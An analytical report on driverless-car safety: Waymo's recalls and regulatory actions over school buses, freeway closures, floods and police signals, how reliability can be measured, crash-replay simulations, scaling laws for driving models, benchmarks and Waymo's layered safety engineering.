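| Pony.ai and WeRide | About 1,000 each (end of 2025) | No regular figures | No | Operating |

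Voluntary disclosure makes the industry look safer than it is, because companies have more reason to publish their mileage when their crash rates are low. Withholding data is only weak evidence of a bad record, though, since companies also do it to keep the data from competitors. When Senator Edward Markey asked in February 2026 how often remote staff helped driverless vehicles, the trucking company Aurora gave no number (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, a shuttle and robotaxi company, told him that such figures could mislead because companies measure them differently. A common reporting rule would remove that objection.

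### Lidar and maps against cameras

Waymo, Cruise and Zoox all chose lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps. Tesla relies on cameras and a single end-to-end network, which is cheaper and should be easier to take to new cities. So far, the safety records of Waymo and Tesla are a poor test of these choices, though people often treat them as one.

Cruise had much the same kinds of sensors as Waymo and still failed. Its cameras had the trapped woman's legs in view, but the software misread the situation, so better sensors alone would not necessarily have helped her. Lidar and maps are not enough to make a fleet safe, but it is harder to say whether a fleet needs them. Tesla's crash rate is higher than Waymo's, but Tesla is at a much earlier stage, and the Cybercab's crashes in driverless service happened at walking or jogging pace. These crashes provide little evidence of whether cameras can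 spot a pedestrian at 40 mph in glare or darkness.

If Tesla's true rate of injury crashes were twice Waymo's, Tesla would need to drive about 13 million miles for its data to have an 80% chance of showing a higher rate. That would take two and a half years at its August 2026 pace, though the fleet is growing. Even a clear difference would not identify the cause, because the companies also differ in their training data, their remote staff and how cautiously they expand.

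### Survivorship among companies

The fleet with the most miles also has the best record, partly because regulators and owners stop fleets that do badly before they build up many miles. Cruise's 5 million miles are less than 2% of Waymo's total. Even if Cruise had injured people at five times Waymo's rate, adding its miles to Waymo's would raise the injury rate by only about 7%. An average across American driverless miles therefore almost entirely reflects Waymo's record.

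Luck may help explain why Waymo was still operating in 2024. When Cruise stopped in October 2023, Waymo had driven only 7.1 million rider-only miles, and a single terrible crash might have stopped it too. But luck cannot explain Waymo's record since then. Waymo has driven 97% of its miles since Cruise stopped, and if its earlier results had been mere luck, they should have worsened over those miles. They have barely done so. The reduction in injury crashes was 85% at 7.1 million miles and is 82% now.

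The selection matters more when predicting how a new system will turn out. In the late 2010s several well-funded companies had similar ambitions, and nobody could be sure which would succeed. An Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Argo AI closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Some of these companies gave up more for financial reasons than for safety reasons, so counting them doesn't give a clean failure rate for the technology. But a forecaster who looks only at Waymo, the company that succeeded, will greatly overestimate the chance that any one company had of getting this far.

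## Recalls and investigations over rare situations

Waymo has the best measured record of any driverless fleet, but it has issued eight safety recalls since February 2024, four of them in 2026. Most concern situations that any one car rarely encounters, such as a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic by hand. Few of the failures behind the recent recalls caused a collision, so they barely affect the crash rates.

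Recalled driverless cars rarely go to a garage for repair. A company that finds a safety defect has to send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and corrects them with new software, often before it files the report. Its first three filings, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 444, 672 and 1,212 cars, and the five since then have covered more. According to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the first three concerned low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles, and problems with towed vehicles.

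| Filed | Cars | Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Software update, finished before filing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Withdrawal from freeways, then a software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Withdrawal from freeways, with a final remedy to follow |
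| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police hand signals | Software update, finished before filing |

In each of its six recall filings up to June 2026, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. Every car running the same software has the same fault, whereas a bad batch of brake parts might affect a few cars in a hundred.

Waymo issued two recalls in roughly its first 50 million driverless miles and four in the next 220 million, so recalls fell per mile. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) suggested instead that these problems were becoming more regular as Waymo expanded. Six recalls are too few to establish a trend, and the count depends partly on how readily a company files them.

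### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers have to stop. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation NHTSA opened on October 17. Because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

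More cases soon emerged. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This had not caused the problem until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. Making room for a bus is usually sensible, and the new prediction method may have been better overall. The fault came from combining the two,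 so tests of either alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. The company updated all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while buses pick up and drop off students, and NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo declined because it believed the software fixes were sufficient.

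The violations continued, with the Austin district counting five in November and another on December 1, according to CBT News. Some of the November cases may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but by December every car had it. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then passed it after a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes clear weather and daylight.

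That incident had a different cause from the one Waymo described in its recall. The update could have removed the original fault and still left other ways for a car to pass a stopped bus.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that NHTSA has made no finding yet and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

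The fix may have lowered the incident rate even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo's weekly mileage doubled between October and March, and the rest of the school year was much longer than the two months between the faulty release and the completed update. If the cars drove four times as many miles in the later period, an even split of incidents would mean the rate per mile fell by three-quarters. But Waymo had presented the update as sufficient, and even a large reduction would fall short of that.

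Human drivers also break this law. A Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and Education Week (2026) described videos of human drivers passing buses alongside Waymos. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this when it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give that rate. The comparison makes Waymo's record look less unusual, though a parent could reasonably expect better from a system that doesn't get impatient or distracted.

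### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway trips in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction.

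Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and filed a recall in June. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car could enter a closed lane because the software rated staying in the open one as more dangerous.

The remedy included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might already be in one. The software also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo added better information on planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and every driverless car had the new software by June 29.

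Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's DMV singled out a November 5 incident in which three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

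On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency said that earlier corrective actions had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo described the incidents as largely isolated, but withdrew from freeways in its other markets too. It still tests there with trained staff at the wheel.

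Waymo filed another recall on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It was still developing a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from the events involving closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The June remedy did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Waymo had more cars in the autumn, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the rate per freeway mile probably fell. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period.

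The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if each of these 24 entries had an independent 12% chance of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of no collisions. Many of the entries happened on the same day, so they were not really independent, and the risk could be higher still. The DMV was concerned that people were working in those lanes.

### Flooded roads

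On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and drove in. Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping, which could lead to a loss of control.

The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 cars in May and called these restrictions an interim remedy. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

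The restrictions soon proved inadequate. Two weeks after the recall, several Waymos ran into floodwater in Atlanta, and one needed recovery, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then suspended its entire service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of the weather, SFist (2026) reported. An operator can only keep cars out of floods it anticipates, and flash floods give little warning, so the cars still have to be able to determine when to stop.

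### Police hand signals

The other November recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A car that obeyed their signal to stop might not stay stopped. Waymo identified the problem after a collision in which one of its cars followed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, so there is little evidence yet about whether the fix works.

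When a passing truck blocks a human driver's view of an officer, the driver assumes the officer is still there and the last instruction still applies. Cruise's and Zoox's software, however, had trouble keeping track of people very close to the car.

### The power cut and the injured child

Neither the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 nor the Santa Monica crash of January 2026 led to a recall. Curry wrote that Waymo's cars did not know how to operate without traffic signals during the power cut. Waymo told the state that the cars overwhelmed remote staff with requests for confirmation, which suggests instead that the software had the rule for dark signals but was too uncertain about when to apply it.

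On January 23, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day. NHTSA recorded one injury and opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 cars. The NTSB is also investigating. The car had braked to 6 mph by the time it hit the child, which must have made the impact much less severe. But a careful driver might already have been going slower near a school, and the speed at impact doesn't show whether the car should have been going slower before it braked.

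### Do the fixes generalise?

In several of these cases, the car correctly stopped for the school bus, slowed for the water or followed the officer's directions, but then did the wrong thing. Better sensors would probably not have helped much, because the software needed to better account for why the car had stopped and what would make it safe to go.

The construction-zone incidents are the best evidence that fixes for such problems can be too narrow. Waymo changed its procedures after its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix, and within a month its cars drove into construction in the Bay Area. It then changed the software, and cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The details varied from a missed ramp sign to a gap between cones, but a human driver can handle all these cases by understanding that workers have closed this part of the road. The repeated failures suggest that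 the software's method of recognizing closures was less general.

Some fixes seem to have lasted. Waymo has not issued another recall over towed vehicles, utility poles, chains or gates. The right response to these physical objects is nearly always to avoid hitting them. A closed lane or an officer's signal is harder because the right response depends on what other people intend. This distinction may explain which fixes last, but it rests on only a few cases, and the lack of further recalls does not prove that the cars have stopped making the earlier mistakes.

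In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. The first time he met a police traffic break in California, he was confused but used common sense, slowing down and staying behind the patrol car. He expects Waymo to work through such situations "recall by recall", much as people learn them with experience. But he responded correctly the first time, and people can often handle a new situation by reasoning from familiar ones. A fleet that needs a separate fix for each new situation would take much longer to learn to handle them.

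If 100 equally common kinds of situation caused all of a fleet's remaining failures, the company would have to fix 90 of these situations to gain one nine of reliability. That would take more than 90 fixes if each one covered only some versions of a situation. Real situations are not equally common, so fixing the most frequent ones first would speed up early progress, but each later fix would achieve less.

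A single change to a learned system can also improve how it handles several situations. For example, a better model of how people behave could help with officers, school buses and construction workers. But the school-bus defect appeared after a general change to prediction, so a company has to recheck old situations whenever it makes that kind of change.

### Shared defects and shared corrections

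Waymo's cars all run the same software, so their errors cluster. The 13 construction-zone entries in spring happened on three days. Seven of them were on May 18, when the first car's mistake did not prevent the other six. Human drivers also make mistakes in clusters, for example when a sign is confusing, but they differ in experience and caution, so some will usually get it right.

The same uniformity makes corrections faster. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the April flood, whereas nobody can update every other driver in a city after one person drives into a flood. Waymo finished the school-bus software update eight weeks after the first known event, and the construction update six weeks after the Bay Area entries. In eight weeks, no regulator could have corrected even the five human drivers who passed the bus in Austin, let alone all the others who do the same.

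Being able to fix a fault across the whole fleet with a software update probably helps explain how Waymo's crash rates have stayed low while its fleet has grown. How much this helps depends on how quickly the company notices a problem and whether the fix also covers similar problems that come up later. Updates can also spread faults. A human driver's bad habit affects only one car, but the August 2025 release introduced the school-bus problem to thousands of cars within weeks.

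When a company can identify a difficult condition in advance, the most dependable correction is to stop driving in it. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone. Waymo acted responsibly when it withdrew before anyone was hurt. But withdrawing reduces what the service can do without making the software better at the task it has dropped. A forecast of reliability should therefore distinguish a fleet that handles construction zones well from one that avoids them, even if neither has any failures.

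### Why there is no failure rate per encounter

Because these situations are rare, the number of failures per mile is a poor measure of how well the cars handle them. A more useful measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally, or the share of freeway closures that they enter, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate either one.

Waymo said in May 2026 that its cars go through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business, and this is the only public information on the number of encounters. At that pace, the cars would have gone through construction zones about 400,000 times between October 1 and November 9, and the 11 known entries would amount to about one in 36,000. But Waymo's figure is not limited to freeways, and its cars drive largely on city streets. If only 1% of the encounters were on freeways, the failure rate there would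 be about one in 360. The two rates differ by a factor of 100, or two nines of reliability, and public data can't show which is closer to the true rate.

The number of failures is also uncertain. The Austin district documented 19 school-bus violations, Waymo's recall filing listed 12 citations across its service areas, and NHTSA's later summary included eight citations from Austin. Los Angeles schools told Education Week they had no documented incidents. The cars may have committed fewer violations there, or nobody may have been recording them.

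In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has not published the number of encounters, and NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential in its public summary. Both figures, broken down by software release, would show whether the November 2025 update reduced the failure rate and by how much.

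The amount of driving required is manageable. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 met one stopped school bus a week, the fleet would reach that number in one week.

Counting the encounters without bias would be harder. If Waymo searched its logs for construction zones using the same software that drives the cars, it would miss the zones that the software had failed to recognise, which matter most. State records of lane closures would avoid this bias because they don't depend on the software. Matching them to the cars' positions would show how many closures the fleet had met and how many it had entered. For school buses, continuous video from the buses would record both the vehicles that stopped and those that did not. It would also show how often human drivers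 stopped on the same streets at the same times of day, as a benchmark.

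## Simulation and model-scaling experiments

In a simulator, engineers can put the same driving software through the same emergency a thousand times, change one detail and count the failures. They can't do this on public roads, where nobody controls how often a driverless car meets a red-light runner or a flooded street, and outsiders rarely learn how often these encounters happen. Developers can also train a series of models that differ only in size and measure how much better the larger ones drive.

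### Replaying fatal crashes

The most detailed published replay of real crashes is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). It tested what Waymo's software would have done in place of the human drivers in fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. There were 107 such crashes, and the researchers obtained usable records for 91. They excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's, such as motorcycles and heavy trucks, and roads that Waymo had not mapped or that had speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes, in which the simulations replaced 91 drivers, one at a time.

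An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and the cars' data recorders. Its staff did not know the purpose of the reconstructions or that Waymo would use them. They worked out each road user's path and speed before the impact, and Waymo loaded these into a three-dimensional map of the same street. The simulator imitated the range, blind spots and delays of the Waymo car's sensors, because software given every exact position would have an unfair advantage.

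Timing was the hardest part. Suppose the original driver was doing 60 mph in a 40 mph zone when another car ran a stop sign. Waymo's software would have kept to 40, so from the same starting point it would have reached the junction later and missed the other car by luck. So the researchers calculated where the two paths would cross if neither driver reacted, and adjusted the Waymo car's start so that both cars would get there together. They began each run with the other car still out of sensor range and let the software drive normally. The other car never braked or swerved, even if its real driver had, which generally made the test harder.

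In each crash, one road user (the initiator) made the unexpected move that led to the collision. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the initiator. Most of the drivers it replaced had run a red light, turned or crossed without a safe gap, or drifted out of their lane. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because software that follows basic rules will avoid such crashes almost by definition.

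The responder's role is a better test of the software, which avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) in that role and reduced the severity of four more. In the other three, someone rear-ended the simulated car. The software avoided 20 of the 32 without hard braking or sharp steering, usually by slowing down early. With only 39 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 82% figure runs from about 66% to 92%.

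The size of the improvement varied a lot among the four less severe crashes. In one, the software reduced the impact speed from the human driver's 39 mph to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of a serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, it reduced the speed only from 43 to 35 mph, and the estimated risk fell from 48% to 37%.

The reconstructions mostly lacked other traffic, so no passing truck could hide the danger from the sensors. The simulated sensors always performed at their typical level. Scanlon and colleagues ran each case five times and kept the worst result, but they did not vary the reconstruction itself. They acknowledged that the software avoided some crashes by small margins, so a slightly different speed or position could have changed the outcome.

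### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Police reported that many of the drivers in fatal crashes were impaired, so outperforming them is a low standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a second study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared the software with a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger, which no real person manages all the time. Waymo calls the model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict".

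The modeled driver at first expects, for example, that an oncoming car will wait before turning left. As the car starts to turn, evidence against this builds up, and the modeled driver reacts when an attentive person typically would. The reaction time therefore depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. Waymo estimated these times from recordings of real driving. Once the modeled driver reacts, it reaches its maximum braking of 8.3 m/s² in a little over a quarter of a second, and it can also swerve.

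The comparison covered only 16 crashes. The researchers excluded the three rear impacts, which neither driver could have prevented, and the 20 crashes that the software had avoided without an emergency manoeuvre. Of the 16, the software avoided 12 (75%) and the attentive-driver model avoided 10 (62.5%). The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model by 84%.

A difference of two crashes could easily be chance. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, because the software did better in all six cases where it or its comparator crashed. If the two were equally good, that would happen about 1 time in 64. But all six cases involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so the result mostly shows that the software reacted faster in that situation.

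The model also took over at whatever speed and position Waymo's software had reached when the emergency began. The study therefore isolated emergency reactions and did not compare the software with a careful person's driving as a whole. In one case, the software had been going faster than the real driver, though within the speed limit, and the model's simulated crash was slightly worse than the original.

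Both studies are dated, since their results for Waymo come from early 2021 software. SAE International published the attentive-driver study in 2026, but Scanlon and colleagues (2026) reported the same figures, so it is not new evidence about current cars. Waymo (2022) says it has also used the model to assess new software releases.

A newer model covers more of what careful drivers do. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that predicts several possible movements by another vehicle. It predicts that the other vehicle will follow the rules until that vehicle visibly breaks one, and it changes its own plan once events differ enough from its predictions. The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the lane.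 With the same settings, it also reproduced how people reacted to a car pulling out at a junction. Waymo (2026) uses the model as its "Reference Driver" and says it can also represent how a driver anticipates trouble. The announcement gives no results for Waymo's cars, so the published comparison with an attentive driver is still based on those 16 crashes.

### How error falls with training compute

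Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested whether larger models and more data make Waymo's software drive better. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Given five seconds of traffic, each model predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It built each prediction by choosing one small movement after another from a fixed list, much as a language model predicts text.

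The researchers measured prediction error as cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what really happened. For the best model at each level of training compute *C*, the loss closely followed

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where *b* is negative and L∞ is a level that more compute would not reduce. Without L∞, this would be a pure power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of L∞ may reflect real unpredictability in traffic, although the researchers mainly suspected limits in their data and in the information they gave the models.

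The ideal model size grew with training compute C as C^0.63, and the ideal number of training examples grew as C^0.44. Ten times the compute therefore called for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same compute. This may be because most driving is routine, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common situations.

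Predicting what happens in a recorded drive is an open-loop test, because the prediction has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test the model drives, and a small error can put the car somewhere the human driver never was. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted their models to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, in much the same way as the prediction loss did.

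This result was important because several earlier studies had found that good predictions did not lead to good driving. Those studies compared different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues varied only the scale of one design. Their result suggests that a developer can use prediction loss to judge whether a bigger version of the same model will drive better, but not to choose between designs.

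More compute may not be a practical way to keep adding nines of reliability. If failures fell in proportion to C^−0.5, gaining one nine (a tenfold reduction in failures) would take 100 times the compute. With an exponent of −0.25, it would take 10,000 times. The experiment varied compute by a little over a hundredfold, which the researchers considered too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance. The best fit also had a floor below which failures would not fall, but this may not be a limit on safety, because a car could fail the test by driving more cautiously than the human driver.

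The study also found that models could learn to predict the Waymo car's movements partly from observations of other vehicles. Ten observed miles helped about as much as two or three miles of demonstration by a safety driver. All the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, though, so footage from ordinary cars might help less.

### Fitting a large model into a car

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 44 feet every second, so if computing takes an extra tenth of a second, the car travels another 4.4 feet before it can react. The onboard computer also has limited power and memory. A model that drives better when run in a data centre may drive worse in a car if it takes too long to produce an answer.

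A car can use the available time to run a small model repeatedly. Baniodeh and colleagues had their models generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures for each scene, then grouped similar ones together. With enough futures, a small model could match a larger one that used the same amount of computing. Beyond a certain point, generating more futures helped little, and the larger model was better. Because the best driving models are fairly small, the researchers expect cars to benefit directly from more training.

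Another way is distillation, which Waymo uses to transfer what its largest models have learned to models that fit in the car. The large model, called the teacher, first processes a scene and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It might put a 70% chance on a cyclist swinging out around a parked van, 25% on the cyclist slowing down and 5% on stopping. Engineers then train a smaller "student" to give the same probabilities, often by minimising

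Σ p log(p/q)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each outcome and *q* is the student's. The recording shows only what one cyclist did, so the teacher's answer contains more information about the alternatives. The teacher can also label scenes that no person has reviewed.

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and it may be less accurate because it is smaller. This loss could easily go unnoticed in an average score. If rare scenes made up 0.03% of the test data and the student got every one wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points. Developers therefore have to test the student separately on rare scenes.

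### Scores on rare scenes

Xu and colleagues built WOD-E2E, a public test of 4,021 clips, from the rare scenes they had found in Waymo's driving logs. A model receives views from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It then proposes the car's path for the next five seconds.

An unusual scene may have several good responses, so human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a danger, a legal violation or a slow reaction, and one for needless braking or poor progress. A model gets the score of the rated path it follows best, with a deduction if it strays too far. The model's score cannot fall below 4.

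The entries to the 2025 challenge that Xu and colleagues describe scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Most were camera-based research models, so their scores are weak evidence about the software in Waymo's cars. The average is also hard to interpret, because a model could score 7.99 by driving fairly well in every scene, or by driving perfectly in two-thirds of them and getting the minimum score in the rest, which would be far more dangerous.

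The top entry, Poutine, was trained with the test's own scoring method as a reward, which probably helped its score more than it would help its driving. The test is also open-loop, so it can't show whether a model would recover from a poor first decision. But it does measure something that older tests miss, since some models that stayed very close to the recorded path scored low by the human raters' standard, and some that strayed further from it scored high.

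### Generated worlds

Fleet data contains only events that the fleet has already encountered, even over millions of miles. To simulate others, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes for its software to drive through. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large, varied set of videos and can generate interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained it further to produce matching lidar data as well as camera images.

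Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and its users, or make the car act differently than it did in a recording. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo's sensors would have detected. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a wrong-facing truck blocking the road. Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive tend to fail when the car leaves its original route, because they have no images of what it would see there. A generative model can fill in the missing parts.

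Waymo has shown that these scenes look realistic, but it didn't publish any driving scores with them. A valid test also needs accurate lidar returns and realistic movement of other vehicles. One generated scene, released in February 2026, shows a flooded residential street. In April, a real Waymo car detected deep water on a faster road and drove in anyway. Waymo may never have tested that exact case, but the incident shows that a company has to simulate the right version of an event and also decide correctly what the car should do.

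*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduced CrashSim, which aims to make generated crashes more realistic by modeling each one as a sequence in which road users form an intention, notice the risk, react and collide. Its crashes matched the timing and braking in real crashes better than those from competing methods. The researchers also compared the mix of 16 crash types with real data, which is a useful check on realism, but a generator that matches past human crashes may leave out new kinds that driverless cars cause.

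### Simulated crashes and the fleet record

Waymo's later driving provides a rough check on the Chandler simulations. The table combines the results for both simulated roles and compares them with the reductions in injury crashes that Waymo reports through June 2026, except that the head-on figure is for airbag crashes.

| Type of crash | Avoided in the Chandler simulations | Fleet's reduction against human drivers |
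|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Head-on | 3 of 3 | 31%, not statistically significant |

One column covers fatal crashes in a single city, while the other mostly covers injuries in five areas. The simulations still predicted the main pattern years in advance, including the weak result for front-to-rear crashes. This only modestly supports the simulator, because anyone might have predicted the same pattern for a driver who obeys the rules and never gets distracted.

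The simulations could not have predicted some of the fleet's other problems. They covered only the first collision in each sequence, so they left out secondary crashes. They also included no cases of a car passing a stopped school bus or driving into a closed freeway lane, the kind of behaviour that later led to recalls.

### Unknown events and simulated people

A fleet's crash rate can be written as

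crashes per mile = Σ eᵢ × fᵢ

where eᵢ is how often the car meets situation *i* per mile and fᵢ is the chance that it crashes each time. Simulation is a cheap way to estimate fᵢ, even for a situation that a car meets once in a million miles. But eᵢ has to come from real roads, and any situation that engineers have not thought of is missing from the sum. If those situations caused half of all serious crashes, the simulated rate would be half the true one, and a billion more simulated miles would not correct it.

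Waymo considers adding every collision it learns about to a collection of thousands of test scenarios, which helps prevent old faults from returning. But as engineers repeatedly test and improve the software on those scenarios, passing them becomes weaker evidence that it will handle new ones. Scanlon and colleagues warned that relying only on the few crashes in their own study could lead developers to fit the software too closely to those crashes.

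The simulated people may also behave unrealistically. The Chandler study assumes a driver who never reacts, which is reasonable in the last second before an impact but not in a merge, where both drivers adjust to each other. Models that learn from recorded traffic are more flexible, but Schumann and colleagues point out that such recordings contain few emergencies. If the simulated driver behind a Waymo always brakes in time, the simulation won't reproduce the rear impacts that are common in the fleet record.

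These assumptions can affect even a count of crashes from road tests. Waymo reported 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area in 2019, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated. In the simulated cases, a safety driver had taken over, and Waymo modeled what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that a realistic result sometimes required simulating other road users' reactions too. Rider-only miles avoid this problem because nobody takes over from the car, so every contact recorded in them actually happened.

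## The engineering and human support around the driving software

Waymo's crash record reflects its whole operation. Trained models drive the cars, but they depend on overlapping sensors, detailed maps, backup brakes, limits on where the cars go, a release process and staff who answer questions the cars send. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. Even the best models still hallucinate, he said, and nobody can hit refresh on a moving car. He has an interest in the argument because he was criticising rivals that rely on a single end-to-end system, but it does describe how Waymo built its own cars.

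| Layer | What it does | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving models | Interpret the scene, predict other road users and propose a path | Yes |
| Sensors and backup hardware | Give overlapping views and keep the car controllable after a fault | No |
| Maps | Supply lanes, rail crossings and road types | No, stored data |
| Path check | Blocks proposed paths that look unsafe | Partly |
| Safe stopping | Finds a place to pull over when the car can't continue | Partly |
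| Operating limits | Keep cars away from some roads, times and weather | No, people set them |
| Release approval and staged expansion | Decide which software drives, and where | No, people decide from test results |
| Remote and roadside staff | Answer questions, handle incidents and retrieve cars | No |

### Sensors, maps and backup hardware

Cameras read signs and signal colours, lidar measures shapes and distances even in the dark, and radar measures speed and works better in rain and fog. If glare blinds a camera, the lidar can still detect a pedestrian. Waymo also duplicates its computing, steering and braking, because a car with nobody at the wheel still has to stop safely after a part breaks.

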